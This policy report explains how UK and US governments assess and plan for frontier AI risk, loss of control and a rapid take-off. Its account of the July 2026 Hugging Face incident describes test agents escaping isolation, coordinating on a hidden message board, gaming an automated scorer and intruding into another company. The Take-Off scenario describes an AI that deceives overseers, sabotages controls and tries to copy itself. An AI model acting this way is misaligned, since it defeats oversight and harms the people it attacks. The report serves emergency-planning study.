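# How governments plan for advanced AI risk and a rapid AI take-off

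## What are governments being asked to plan for?

Government planning for advanced AI risk is the branch of national security and emergency planning that deals with the most capable AI systems. Planners consider what such systems might do, how quickly they might improve, and what a state could do if it lost control of events. Much of the shared vocabulary dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where world leaders called for a common evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of that evidence base. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The report recommends no policies, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts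 early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The usage goes back to the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* for the Bletchley summit, where a model must match or exceed "today's most advanced models" to qualify. The most advanced models of 2023 are far behind those of 2026, so a plan that names particular systems goes out of date.

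*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a hypothetical system that matches or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Its arrival would be a poor signal to start planning, because a system could be dangerous in one field, such as hacking, while still weak in others.

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. A strong loop could cause a *take-off*, a period in which AI capabilities accelerate sharply. The British government has published a scenario under that name. A slow take-off would spread over many years and a fast one would take months or a few years, though no agreed line separates them. For planners, the practical dividing line is whether institutions have time to respond. A legislature could pass a statute during a slow take-off, but in a fast one the government would have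 to rely mostly on the powers, staff and plans it already had.

Definitions of *loss of control* differ. Bengio and colleagues use the term for a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) bases a planning framework on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Governments need a response plan for cases where control can still be regained. No response plan helps when it can't, so governments have to prepare beforehand by making infrastructure harder for a rogue system to seize.

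Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions and found that even the two with the widest expert backing disagree. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves room for recovery, while the first edition of the international report described no clear way back. They suggest thinking in degrees. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example. They draw the line between the first two at the economic damage that US agencies use to mark an event as national in scale. Without some such line, they warn, officials may cry wolf over minor failures and then miss the early signs of a major one. (US agencies, which since autumn 2026 have called AI "super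 intelligence" or SI, set a much lower bar for what they term an SI control incident.)

According to Bengio and colleagues, a severe loss of control requires an AI system that can undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and a deployment that gives it enough access to do harm. Stix and colleagues focus on deployment because researchers still understand too little about the other two. For example, an operator can limit an AI system's access to a power grid without first understanding what happens inside the model.

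People could also lose control passively, by gradually handing over too many decisions to AI, even if no system ever resists them. Emergency planners would then have no incident to respond to.

### Four kinds of danger

Loss of control is one of four dangers that planners have to distinguish, because different departments handle them and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm, and security planners worry most about biological weapons and cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This shows only that the developers were uncertain, and Bengio and colleagues add that it is hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds attackers back. The evidence on cyberattacks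 is firmer. In one competition an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal with little human oversight, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix vulnerabilities, so it remains uncertain which side gains more.

Concentration of power is almost the reverse of loss of control, because the AI system does exactly what its owner wants. The owner, whether a company, a government or a faction inside one, gains power that courts, voters and rivals can no longer check. A measure against one danger can worsen the other. For example, putting all frontier AI under a few trusted organisations might make escape less likely but abuse of power more likely. Bengio and colleagues do not devote a chapter to the subject, but they report some relevant figures. Developing a leading system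 from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and one study estimated that a single AI company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. These figures describe concentrated resources. The claim that such concentration could lead to political domination rests on argument, since no one has measured it.

The fourth danger is economic shock, above all a rapid loss of jobs or wages. Around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones include tasks that AI could perform or assist with. National studies in the United States and Denmark found no relationship between that exposure and overall employment, although other research found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Economists who expect severe effects generally assume that AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. Speed matters a lot here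 too, because a finance ministry can adapt tax, benefits and retraining over fifteen years of gradual change but would struggle to do so in three.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Loss of control was a subject of laboratory studies until an incident in the summer of 2026 made it a matter for emergency planning. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into software, with reduced safeguards and on computers that it had tried to isolate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents running on these models escaped the isolation, reached the internet and, without any human directing them to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

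OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier AI, investigated their behaviour with Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had unsolvable tasks and looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI says a main driver of the attack was the search for ready-made solutions, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the automated scorer judged answers. Either way, the attack was unnecessary for many agents, which already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted.

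The dates matter most to a planner. The first message between agents appeared on 12 May. In late May an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what it meant, and testing resumed. The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 10 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing the source. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company made the connection on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July. The alert came nine days after the intrusion began and almost ten weeks after the first message. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs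 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the signs that the company missed or did not act on.

The independent check has limits. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which left out most of the earlier warning signs, and could redact any non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It reported that OpenAI made no unexplained redactions that mattered to the conclusions.

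The incident, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", was not loss of control under the international report's definition, because the company stopped the test runs and quarantined the model. But it weakens one of the report's judgements. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends before December 2025, wrote that AI agents could not yet sustain long autonomous operations, and that models that tried to undermine oversight usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Seven months later, agents kept up a joint operation for days across the systems of two companies. Nobody knows how they would have fared against a determined effort to shut them down, because OpenAI made none until the end.

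### How emergency planning works

Most proposals for AI borrow the routine governments already use for floods, pandemics and power cuts. Officials first assess risks by listing what could go wrong over a set number of years and judging how likely and how severe each event would be. They then turn the important risks into scenarios, which are short accounts of a bad but believable case with enough detail to plan against. For example, "Several hundred AI agents have entered a cloud provider's systems, and the company that runs them does not know it" is specific enough to use, while "A cyber incident involving AI" is too vague.

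Governments use the scenario to identify the response capabilities they need, meaning the things they must be able to do. In this case, a government must learn of the intrusion within hours, establish that AI agents and not human hackers are behind it, find out who operates them, and get the right computers switched off. Each of these abilities requires people, equipment and often a legal power. The government then chooses a lead body, a department that is responsible for the risk and brings the others together. That department writes a plan setting out who calls whom, who may order what, and what the public is told. It then rehearses the plan, usually by walking officials through an invented crisis, to find problems such as a wrong duty phone number or two agencies that each expected the other to act. Officials revise the plan after an exercise, a real incident or a new risk assessment,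 and then the cycle starts again.

The plan usually follows the course of an incident. For AI, Gruetzemacher lists detection, verification, response and recovery, a sequence close to the standard American guidance for computer security incidents. He adds resilience, by which he means reducing in advance the damage from an incident or from the shutdown meant to stop it. He also notes that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. Parts of the response would then have to be automatic, as when a stock exchange halts trading after a sharp fall.

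Risk assessment, the first step of the routine, works poorly for AI. Officials can use decades of river levels to assess flood risk, but to assess the risk of losing control of AI they have laboratory experiments, a handful of incidents and conflicting expert opinions.

### Why speed matters to planners

The routine also depends on a risk staying roughly the same between revisions. Growth in the *task horizon* illustrates the problem. The task horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Researchers gave AI models 170 tasks in research and software engineering, some taking a person minutes and others days. Bengio and colleagues report that the horizon at a 50% success rate grew from a few seconds in 2019 to 2.5 hours in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

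If a government revises its plans every two years and the horizon doubles every d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(24/d) between revisions.

- With a doubling time of seven months there are about 3.4 doublings, and the horizon grows roughly 11-fold.
- With a doubling time of four months there are six doublings, and the horizon grows 64-fold.

The plan was written with a system in mind that could do an afternoon's work. From the 2025 figure of 2.5 hours, eleven-fold growth gives about 27 hours, a little over three working days, and 64-fold growth gives 160 hours, a full working month.

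A small error in the expected growth rate compounds over a planning cycle. If planners expect the horizon to double every seven months and it doubles every four, they will underestimate it by a factor of about six at the end of a two-year cycle. If they revise every year, the factor is about two and a half. Shorter cycles therefore reduce the error even when nobody can forecast the rate.

The task horizon is a narrow measure, however. A system with a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, and in the same period AI agents could reliably complete only some programming tasks of about half an hour. The tasks used to measure the horizon come from software and research, so the trend may not hold for running a hospital or growing a virus. The horizon also does not measure whether a system tends to misbehave, what access people have given it, or how many firms use it.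 The seven-month doubling time is an average since 2019 and may not match the current rate, let alone the rate in two years' time.

### The disagreement over timelines

Forecasters disagree widely about how AI will progress. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, drew up four scenarios for 2030, all of which it considers plausible. In the first, progress stalls at roughly the level of 2025. In the second, progress slows, and AI systems become useful assistants that still cannot robustly learn new skills. In the third, progress continues at its current rate, and AI can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people across cognitive work, helped by AI's growing contribution to AI research.

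Those who expect slow progress point to costs and bottlenecks. The computing power for one frontier training run already costs about $500 million, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue disappoints, investors may stop funding these runs, which would slow the growth in computing power that has driven much of the progress. Those who expect progress to continue reply that chips and energy look sufficient to sustain current growth until about 2030, if funding continues.

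Forecasters disagree most sharply about recursive self-improvement. In a pilot study, researchers asked how likely it was that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert said 20%, while the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of prediction, said 8%. Estimates rose to 18% when forecasters were told to assume that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. That figure presumably refers to the superforecasters, since the experts started at 20%. So even when forecasters assume that AI is very capable at research, they mostly doubt that a sudden jump in progress would follow.

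They have some reason for doubt, because although developers routinely use AI to write training code and generate data, that is some way from a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI. On one benchmark of AI research engineering, agents beat people at two-hour tasks but did worse at eight-hour ones. Real research also has vague goals and large experiments, and it can take a long time to learn whether an idea worked. Writing code faster does not shorten an experiment that needs weeks of computing. But if each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next one easier, decades of progress could happen in years. Bengio and colleagues find too little evidence to say how strong this feedback is or will become.

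Experts who agree about the technology can still disagree about how quickly people will adopt it. Programmers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years of release. A diagnostic system that performs as well as a doctor in research settings often needs another three to five years to reach hospitals. Slow adoption would give governments time to prepare for the economic shock, but much less protection against an accident inside an AI company, which runs its newest systems before anyone else does.

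## Does advanced AI appear in national risk assessments?

Britain's national risk assessment treats AI as a slow pressure on the country rather than an emergency that could begin on a particular day. Much of British emergency planning starts from this assessment. The government assigns a lead department and a planning scenario to a risk with its own entry, but handles a slow pressure through policy work.

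### How officials score a risk

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) and publishes a public version, the National Risk Register. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and covers 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. To be included, a risk must be able to do substantial harm to safety, security or critical systems at a national level, according to the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* website.

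Each risk is assigned to a lead government department, which handles the subject day to day. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the plan of the same name, this department estimates the risk's likelihood and impact using a common method. Panels of outside experts then challenge the result. When the UK government (2025) published the original plan, there were eight standing panels, each with an independent chair. Officials also now update the NSRA several times a year instead of waiting for a complete new edition.

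Departments score one version of each risk, the "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines it as the worst plausible version after officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. In the scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill.

Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Officials consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment, and the most severe consequences drive the score. Likelihood also runs from 1 to 5:

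| Likelihood score | Chance of the scenario within the assessment period |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | above 25% |

The assessment period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, because malicious threats change faster. Each risk's impact and likelihood scores place it in one cell of a five-by-five matrix. A pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which makes it one of the most serious risks in the register.

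Each boundary on the likelihood scale is five times the one below it, so expert estimates that differ by a factor of two or three will often fall in the same band. The scale works well for ordinary disagreement of this kind, but badly when estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

### What a listing brings

According to the UK government, each risk in the NSRA has a lead department that plans for it. The Cabinet Office shares leadership on the few risks that could disrupt the whole of society. The government also gives the NSRA and a set of planning assumptions to local resilience forums, which are groups of police, councils, health services and others that prepare for emergencies in their area. Officials then use the NSRA's scenarios to test whether the country could cope.

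Listing a risk does not guarantee a good plan for it. Severe space weather, such as a solar storm that damages power grids and satellites, has its own entry. But the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that the centre of government did not fully know how different sectors would respond, including whether they would use a plan written for space weather or a generic one. Few exercises had tested this. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which now coordinates that risk, also leads on AI.

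### AI as a chronic risk

The government divides risks into acute and chronic. An acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk erodes the economy, security or way of life over years. The 2026 guide gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The government usually responds to chronic risks by changing strategy or policy rather than mounting an emergency operation.

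In February 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) made no commitment. He said that the 2025 register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that DSIT keeps a separate AI risk register which does include loss-of-control scenarios.

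The next edition followed five months later. The UK government's guide describes seven new risks:

- a cyberattack on water infrastructure
- a cyberattack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a "digital resilience failure" like the global IT outage of July 2024
- interference in democracy
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

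Several of these could involve AI, but none is about an AI system acting outside human control. The register appeared the day after the Hugging Face intrusion ended and two days before anyone disclosed it.

AI affects the scores indirectly. At every update, departments must produce evidence of how chronic risks worsen acute ones. For cyberattacks, the government notes that AI makes attacks faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. This is a reasonable way to handle misuse. If criminals shut down a water company, the people who restore the supply face much the same job whether or not the criminals used AI. The government uses similar reasoning in its general planning, preparing for the consequences that many emergencies share, whatever the cause.

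The argument is weaker for loss of control, because preparing for a power cut does not prepare anyone to trace rogue AI agents and shut them down. Officials could keep AI as a chronic risk and add an acute entry for a sudden AI incident. The government already takes this approach to climate change, which it lists as a chronic risk, with separate acute entries for the floods and heatwaves that climate change makes more likely.

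The NSRA could include an AI scenario even though the public register does not, because the government withholds some highly sensitive risks from the public version.

### What the chronic analysis covers

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 long-running risks. Officials gave none of them a likelihood score because they considered probabilities less useful for systemic, ongoing problems. They reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another.

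The four-page AI entry concentrates on frontier AI. Most of it concerns biased decisions, privacy, fraud, child abuse images, disinformation, cyberattacks and jobs. It also covers the possible loss of income tax revenue if automation leaves fewer people in work. A diagram includes the risk that frontier AI may help someone design biological weapons. Looking further ahead, officials are unsure how many jobs AI will displace, and they warn that an arms race between countries could make international agreement harder.

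The entry acknowledges that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but it contains no loss-of-control or take-off scenario. It also risks going out of date. Its estimate that the computing power used in training doubles every three to four months comes from a 2023 review. The government plans a new edition before the end of the current Parliament, which can run until 2029.

Other parts of the British state were already taking loss of control more seriously. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of the Security Service (MI5), used part of his annual threat update to discuss "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might evade human control, according to the House of Lords Library. He said it would be reckless to ignore the possibility of harm, though he was not predicting a Hollywood film. Within DSIT, a Central AI Risk Function has worked with the UK AI Security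 Institute (AISI) since autumn 2023 to reduce such risks. AISI tests frontier AI for the government.

The July 2026 progress report on resilience reflects little of this concern. In its survey of longer-term challenges, the Cabinet Office gives AI and other new technology one paragraph, which covers the economy, jobs, social trust, cyberattacks and deepfakes. It promises to "continue to explore the challenges". The report offers much more on pandemics, including a new strategy and the largest national pandemic exercise in British history.

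DSIT's own register partly fills the gap. Jarvis said it covers the full range of AI risks to the country, from defence to the economy. He did not say how DSIT scores these risks or whether each one requires a response plan, as risks in the NSRA do.

### Does the method exclude advanced AI?

Some critics think the problem lies in the method. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the NSRA excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. If that were right, officials would have to leave out many severe AI scenarios even if they were worried about them. But the claim rests on a 2018 journal article and a 2021 House of Lords report, and the government has since changed its method.

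The two-year limit now applies only to malicious risks, and other risks get five years. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reported the same split in the 2023 register. The government uses "malicious" for people who seek to do harm, so a terrorist attack planned with the help of AI would get two years, while an accidental loss of control would presumably get five.

The likelihood floor is harder to check. The government's guide mentions no floor when it explains the scales, and the lowest band covers everything below 0.2%, but the classified method may still have one. Even without a floor, the scale gives the same score to all risks with less than a 0.2% chance over five years, which is about 1 in 2,500 a year. For example, a risk at 1 in 3,000 a year and a risk at 1 in 100,000 a year both score 1.

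Mengesha and colleagues' claim about the two-year limit is therefore out of date, and their claim about the floor is unproven. But they have a point that the method fits AI poorly, for three reasons.

- **The scenario leaves out extremes.** Officials remove highly unlikely outcomes before they score anything. A permanent loss of control could drop out at that stage, without anyone having estimated its likelihood.
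- **The impact scale has a ceiling.** A national power cut scores 5. Human extinction would also score 5, because there is no higher number.
- **One likelihood covers the whole period.** If task horizons kept doubling every seven months, they would grow about 380-fold in five years. An official would have to give a single figure for today's systems and for systems that hardly resemble them.

### Three experts and one scenario

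An invented example shows what happens when experts disagree widely. Suppose several thousand AI agents, running on rented computers in five countries, disrupt payments and hospital systems across Britain for three weeks before anyone can shut them all down. Nobody intended the disruption, so the assessment period is five years. Three experts agree that the impact would be catastrophic, scoring 5, but disagree about the likelihood.

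If such an event has the same chance *p* each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5.

| Expert | Chance per year | Chance in five years | Likelihood score | Cell of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 20 | 22.6% | 4 | impact 5, likelihood 4 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2 | impact 5, likelihood 2 |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 1 | impact 5, likelihood 1 |

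Expert A puts the scenario in the same cell as the next pandemic, while expert C puts it in the lowest likelihood band. The department has to pick one cell, and averaging the three estimates doesn't settle which. The mean is 7.7%, which scores 4, but the median is 0.5%, which scores 2. Officials could therefore move the scenario two rows on the matrix by choosing a different kind of average, with no new evidence about AI.

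Whether a risk is classed as malicious or non-malicious can also change its score. If someone had released the agents deliberately, the assessment period would be two years. Expert B's figure of 1 in 1,000 a year would then give a chance of just under 0.2%, and the score would fall from 2 to 1 even though the yearly chance was the same.

Mengesha and colleagues note that expert timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude. Ministers should know about this spread, which a single cell in a risk matrix cannot show, because it means nobody can responsibly rule the scenario out.

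### The House of Lords' criticism

A House of Lords committee had found similar faults before AI became a pressing case. It examined the system during the Covid-19 pandemic, heard 85 witnesses, took evidence on AI among other subjects, and read a restricted version of the NSRA. The committee concluded in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the assessment neglected chronic risks and risks that set off others, and had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks". It also said that scores for likelihood and impact could give false confidence, especially about which risks to put first.

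Covid-19 was the committee's best evidence. The government had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority risks for a decade, but it had planned for influenza. In its 2017 public register, it suggested that a new infectious disease of the coronavirus type might cause up to 100 deaths. When the House of Lords (2023) debated the report, the committee's chair compared that figure with the actual toll of about 211,000. An AI entry could fail in the same way if planners identified the right kind of emergency but prepared for the wrong scenario, such as one escaped model when they would actually face hundreds of agents working together.

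In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton argued to the committee that the NSRA poorly captures both low-probability risks and risks whose probability is difficult to estimate. Astronomers can calculate that an asteroid strike is rare, but the probability of losing control of AI is hard to estimate. Officials who give loss of control a low score for that reason are treating their uncertainty as evidence that it is unlikely.

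The committee wanted an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, under a Government Chief Risk Officer, to audit the country's readiness. It also wanted a more dynamic risk assessment tied directly to preparation. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022) agreed with the spirit of the report, accepted many of its recommendations and rejected two. It defended the NSRA's use of one method for malicious and non-malicious risks, which lets ministers compare a terrorist attack with a flood. The government promised to improve the method after a review with the Royal Academy of Engineering, and to think further about the independent office.

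Several later changes address the committee's complaints. Officials now update risks on a rolling basis, outside panels challenge them, and chronic risks have their own analysis. The chronic risk analysis gave AI four pages, but it included no likelihoods, worst-case scenarios or emergency plans.

The government is reviewing the NSRA's method again and considering using several scenarios for each risk. Any changes would start from 2027. Using several scenarios would suit AI because officials could compare a contained incident with a much worse one, though it would not settle how likely either is.

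### Testing whether the country could cope

The government also examines its preparations in ways that depend less on likelihood. In the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review, officials measure 23 response capabilities against the reasonable worst-case scenarios. In 2026, for the first time, a dedicated team "red-teamed" the assessment, looking for weaknesses and challenging the conclusions, with support from the Government Office for Science. The Cabinet Office reports that the government is acting on the systemic problems that emerged, but does not describe them.

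The Cabinet Office is also setting up independent panels of technical experts from outside government. These panels, which have a different role from those that challenge NSRA scores, will examine whether the plans for the most severe, society-wide crises would work, and recommend improvements. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025 with its training body, the UK Resilience Academy, but has not yet launched the full programme. The panels partly provide the independent scrutiny that the Lords wanted, although the Cabinet Office still runs the programme.

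Both checks could be valuable for AI, because officials can ask whether they could respond to an event without knowing how likely it is. But both take their scenarios from the existing risk assessment. Testers given a flood scenario will find weaknesses in flood response. They may also discover that departments communicate badly or that emergency telecoms are fragile, and knowing this would help in an AI incident too. They are unlikely to ask who can order a cloud company to shut down a set of computers unless a scenario involves such a shutdown.

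Mengesha and colleagues call the National Capabilities Assessment the UK's only current route for preparing for an acute AI emergency. That may be an overstatement, because DSIT has loss-of-control scenarios in its own risk register. But they are right that the assessment needs AI scenarios. The government could draw on the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes possible futures to inform policymakers but is not a statement of policy.

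### The United States

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires a risk assessment that covers a much longer period. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must coordinate this assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. Global catastrophic risks are those that could seriously set back civilisation across the world, and existential risks are those that could end in human extinction. Even the least severe risks the Act covers are therefore at about the top of the British impact scale.

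The research organisation RAND produced an assessment for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024 that treats AI as a possible catastrophe in its own right, alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid and severe climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. Looking further ahead helps with scenarios that seem remote today, but it makes forecasting harder, since nobody has a good basis for estimating what AI systems will do in 2050.

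The US intelligence agencies assess threats separately, in an Annual Threat Assessment. The latest came out in March 2026. Duley (2026) expects its arguments to influence domestic as well as foreign policy, in a commentary titled *2026 Annual Threat Assessment*. This kind of assessment warns policymakers about threats but, unlike the British system, does not give each one a lead department and a scenario to rehearse.

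The 2022 Act comes closer to that, because it also calls for a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe and an exercise to test it. RAND's assessment can inform such a strategy but cannot replace it, because an emergency manager who knows that AI is one of six catastrophic hazards still needs to know whom to call and what to switch off.

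## What do government scenarios say about a rapid take-off?

The British government has published a scenario, Take-Off, in which AI systems overtake human experts in 2029 and slip out of human control without their operators noticing. It is one of five in *AI Scenarios 2030*, released on 15 June 2026 by the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. The office wrote the scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Officials from 13 departments and agencies, including the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops for the scenarios. Outside reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

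A foresight scenario describes a whole world, in this case the world of 2030 as seen from Britain, so that officials can ask whether their policies would still work in it. It is broader than the "reasonable worst-case scenario" in a national risk assessment, which covers a single emergency.

### How officials built the scenarios

The method dates from 2023, when the Government Office for Science prepared its first set of scenarios for the Bletchley summit. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes how officials began with 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": AI capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and the geopolitical context. They defined two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty, such as tightly controlled access and open access, which gives 32 (2^5) possible combinations.

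Officials then compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made little sense. That left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed to the project.

The 2026 update keeps the method, but officials now score each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. There are six uncertainties because officials separated job displacement from AI adoption. Firms can use AI widely without replacing many workers, and a single score for both would hide this.

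| Scenario | AI capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for access means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that the best systems are affordable. A high score for security means that AI systems act as intended and misuse does less damage. The scale covers only what officials consider plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for AI capability means systems well beyond those of 2026. (An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the scenario itself has a 3.)

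Six uncertainties with two extremes each allow 64 combinations, so five scenarios leave gaps. The highest AI capability appears only once, together with the lowest scores for security and cooperation. No scenario shows a take-off in which AI systems behave well or rival states work together. Officials chose this combination because they expect safety measures to lag behind AI capability and powerful systems to feed an arms race, but they also acknowledge that very capable AI could push countries to cooperate. A department that relies on Take-Off alone will find it hard to tell which of its problems come from the speed of change and which from AI systems with the wrong goals.

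### Five versions of 2030

AI progress slows in the first two scenarios. In Slow Burn, shortages of computing power and specialised data limit progress after 2028, and a market slump that year leads developers to focus on selling existing products. Firms give AI limited access to their systems, job losses mostly affect junior staff, and defenders generally keep up with attackers. AI is equally capable in Open Frontier, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, come close to the best commercial ones. Both businesses and criminals get cheap tools, and attackers generally outpace defenders. China becomes the main AI supplier outside the United States and Europe.

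In the next two scenarios, rapid progress continues until AI systems match an average person at most cognitive tasks and can complete projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most work, unemployment remains stable, and allies agree on safety standards after a series of dangerous incidents. In Transformation Economy, AI systems are generally safe, but firms use them to replace staff. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and much of the profit goes to two American companies that most users depend on.

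Officials may have been cautious about what continued progress means. Their introduction cites METR's finding that the task horizon grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which means it doubled roughly every three months. At that pace, it would reach a working month of 160 hours in early 2027, after fewer than four more doublings. An annex to the scenarios uses an older estimate of seven months per doubling, which would delay the date to spring 2028, still well before 2030.

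The comparison is rough because the task horizon is a narrow measure, while the scenarios describe reliable performance in most kinds of office work. The Government Office for Science also says it did not simply extrapolate from any one benchmark. Still, planners should be wary of assuming they have until 2030 to prepare for the middle scenarios.

### Inside the Take-Off scenario

The Take-Off scenario begins when AI automates AI research and sets off recursive self-improvement. Developers also benefit from more computing power and more efficient methods. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and by a wide margin in software, AI research and cybersecurity. They learn continuously, rarely make mistakes and can pursue a goal over any length of time. So many of them coordinate, and so quickly, that people cannot supervise them directly. Decades of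 scientific breakthroughs happen in a few years, although clinical trials still delay new medicines.

**Control.** Humans lose control gradually. During training, the leading AI system acquires goals that lead it to resist human control, without its developers realising. Because the United States and China are racing each other, the people in charge dismiss safety concerns and let the AI run critical systems. It secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. According to a leaked memo, it may have tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks like a one-off or a false alarm, and each fix seems to work. Its internal reasoning is too opaque for anyone to check. People still sign off on major decisions, but they struggle to understand the AI's recommendations and almost always approve them.

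The crisis in this scenario has no visible start. Response plans begin with detection, but here the AI system deceives the people responsible for detecting the problem, so a government that waited for the operator to confirm an incident might wait indefinitely. Because the only public warning is the leaked memo, the government might have to start its response from a whistleblower's claim that the operator denies.

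**Jobs.** Companies use AI "drop-in remote workers" for jobs that people could do from home. Unemployment rises above recession levels, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, often on lower pay. Yet the economy grows as fast as it did in the boom after the Second World War. Officials explain this growth by assuming that owners of capital receive most of the gains and keep demand high through investment and luxury spending. In Transformation Economy, by contrast, falling wages reduce spending enough to cancel out almost all of the expected growth. Tax revenues could fall in both scenarios, because Britain taxes wages and fewer people would earn them.

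**Relations between states.** The US government and the leading American companies have formed a partnership that controls access to the best systems. China has nationalised its AI sector and is close behind. Britain and the other US allies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Canada, Australia and New Zealand) get limited access several months after the US government, and the public waits several months more. The rivalry is as tense as the Cold War, because states fear that even a small lead in AI would let an enemy disable their defences with cyberattacks. Automated systems speed up military decisions and make it hard to tell who launched an attack, so governments could start a war by accident. Britain and other middle powers have lost much of their influence.

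If AISI could test a model only months after the US government started using it, British ministers might not learn of a danger until the model was already in use in critical systems. The Government Office for Science notes that a six-month lag matters more when progress is rapid.

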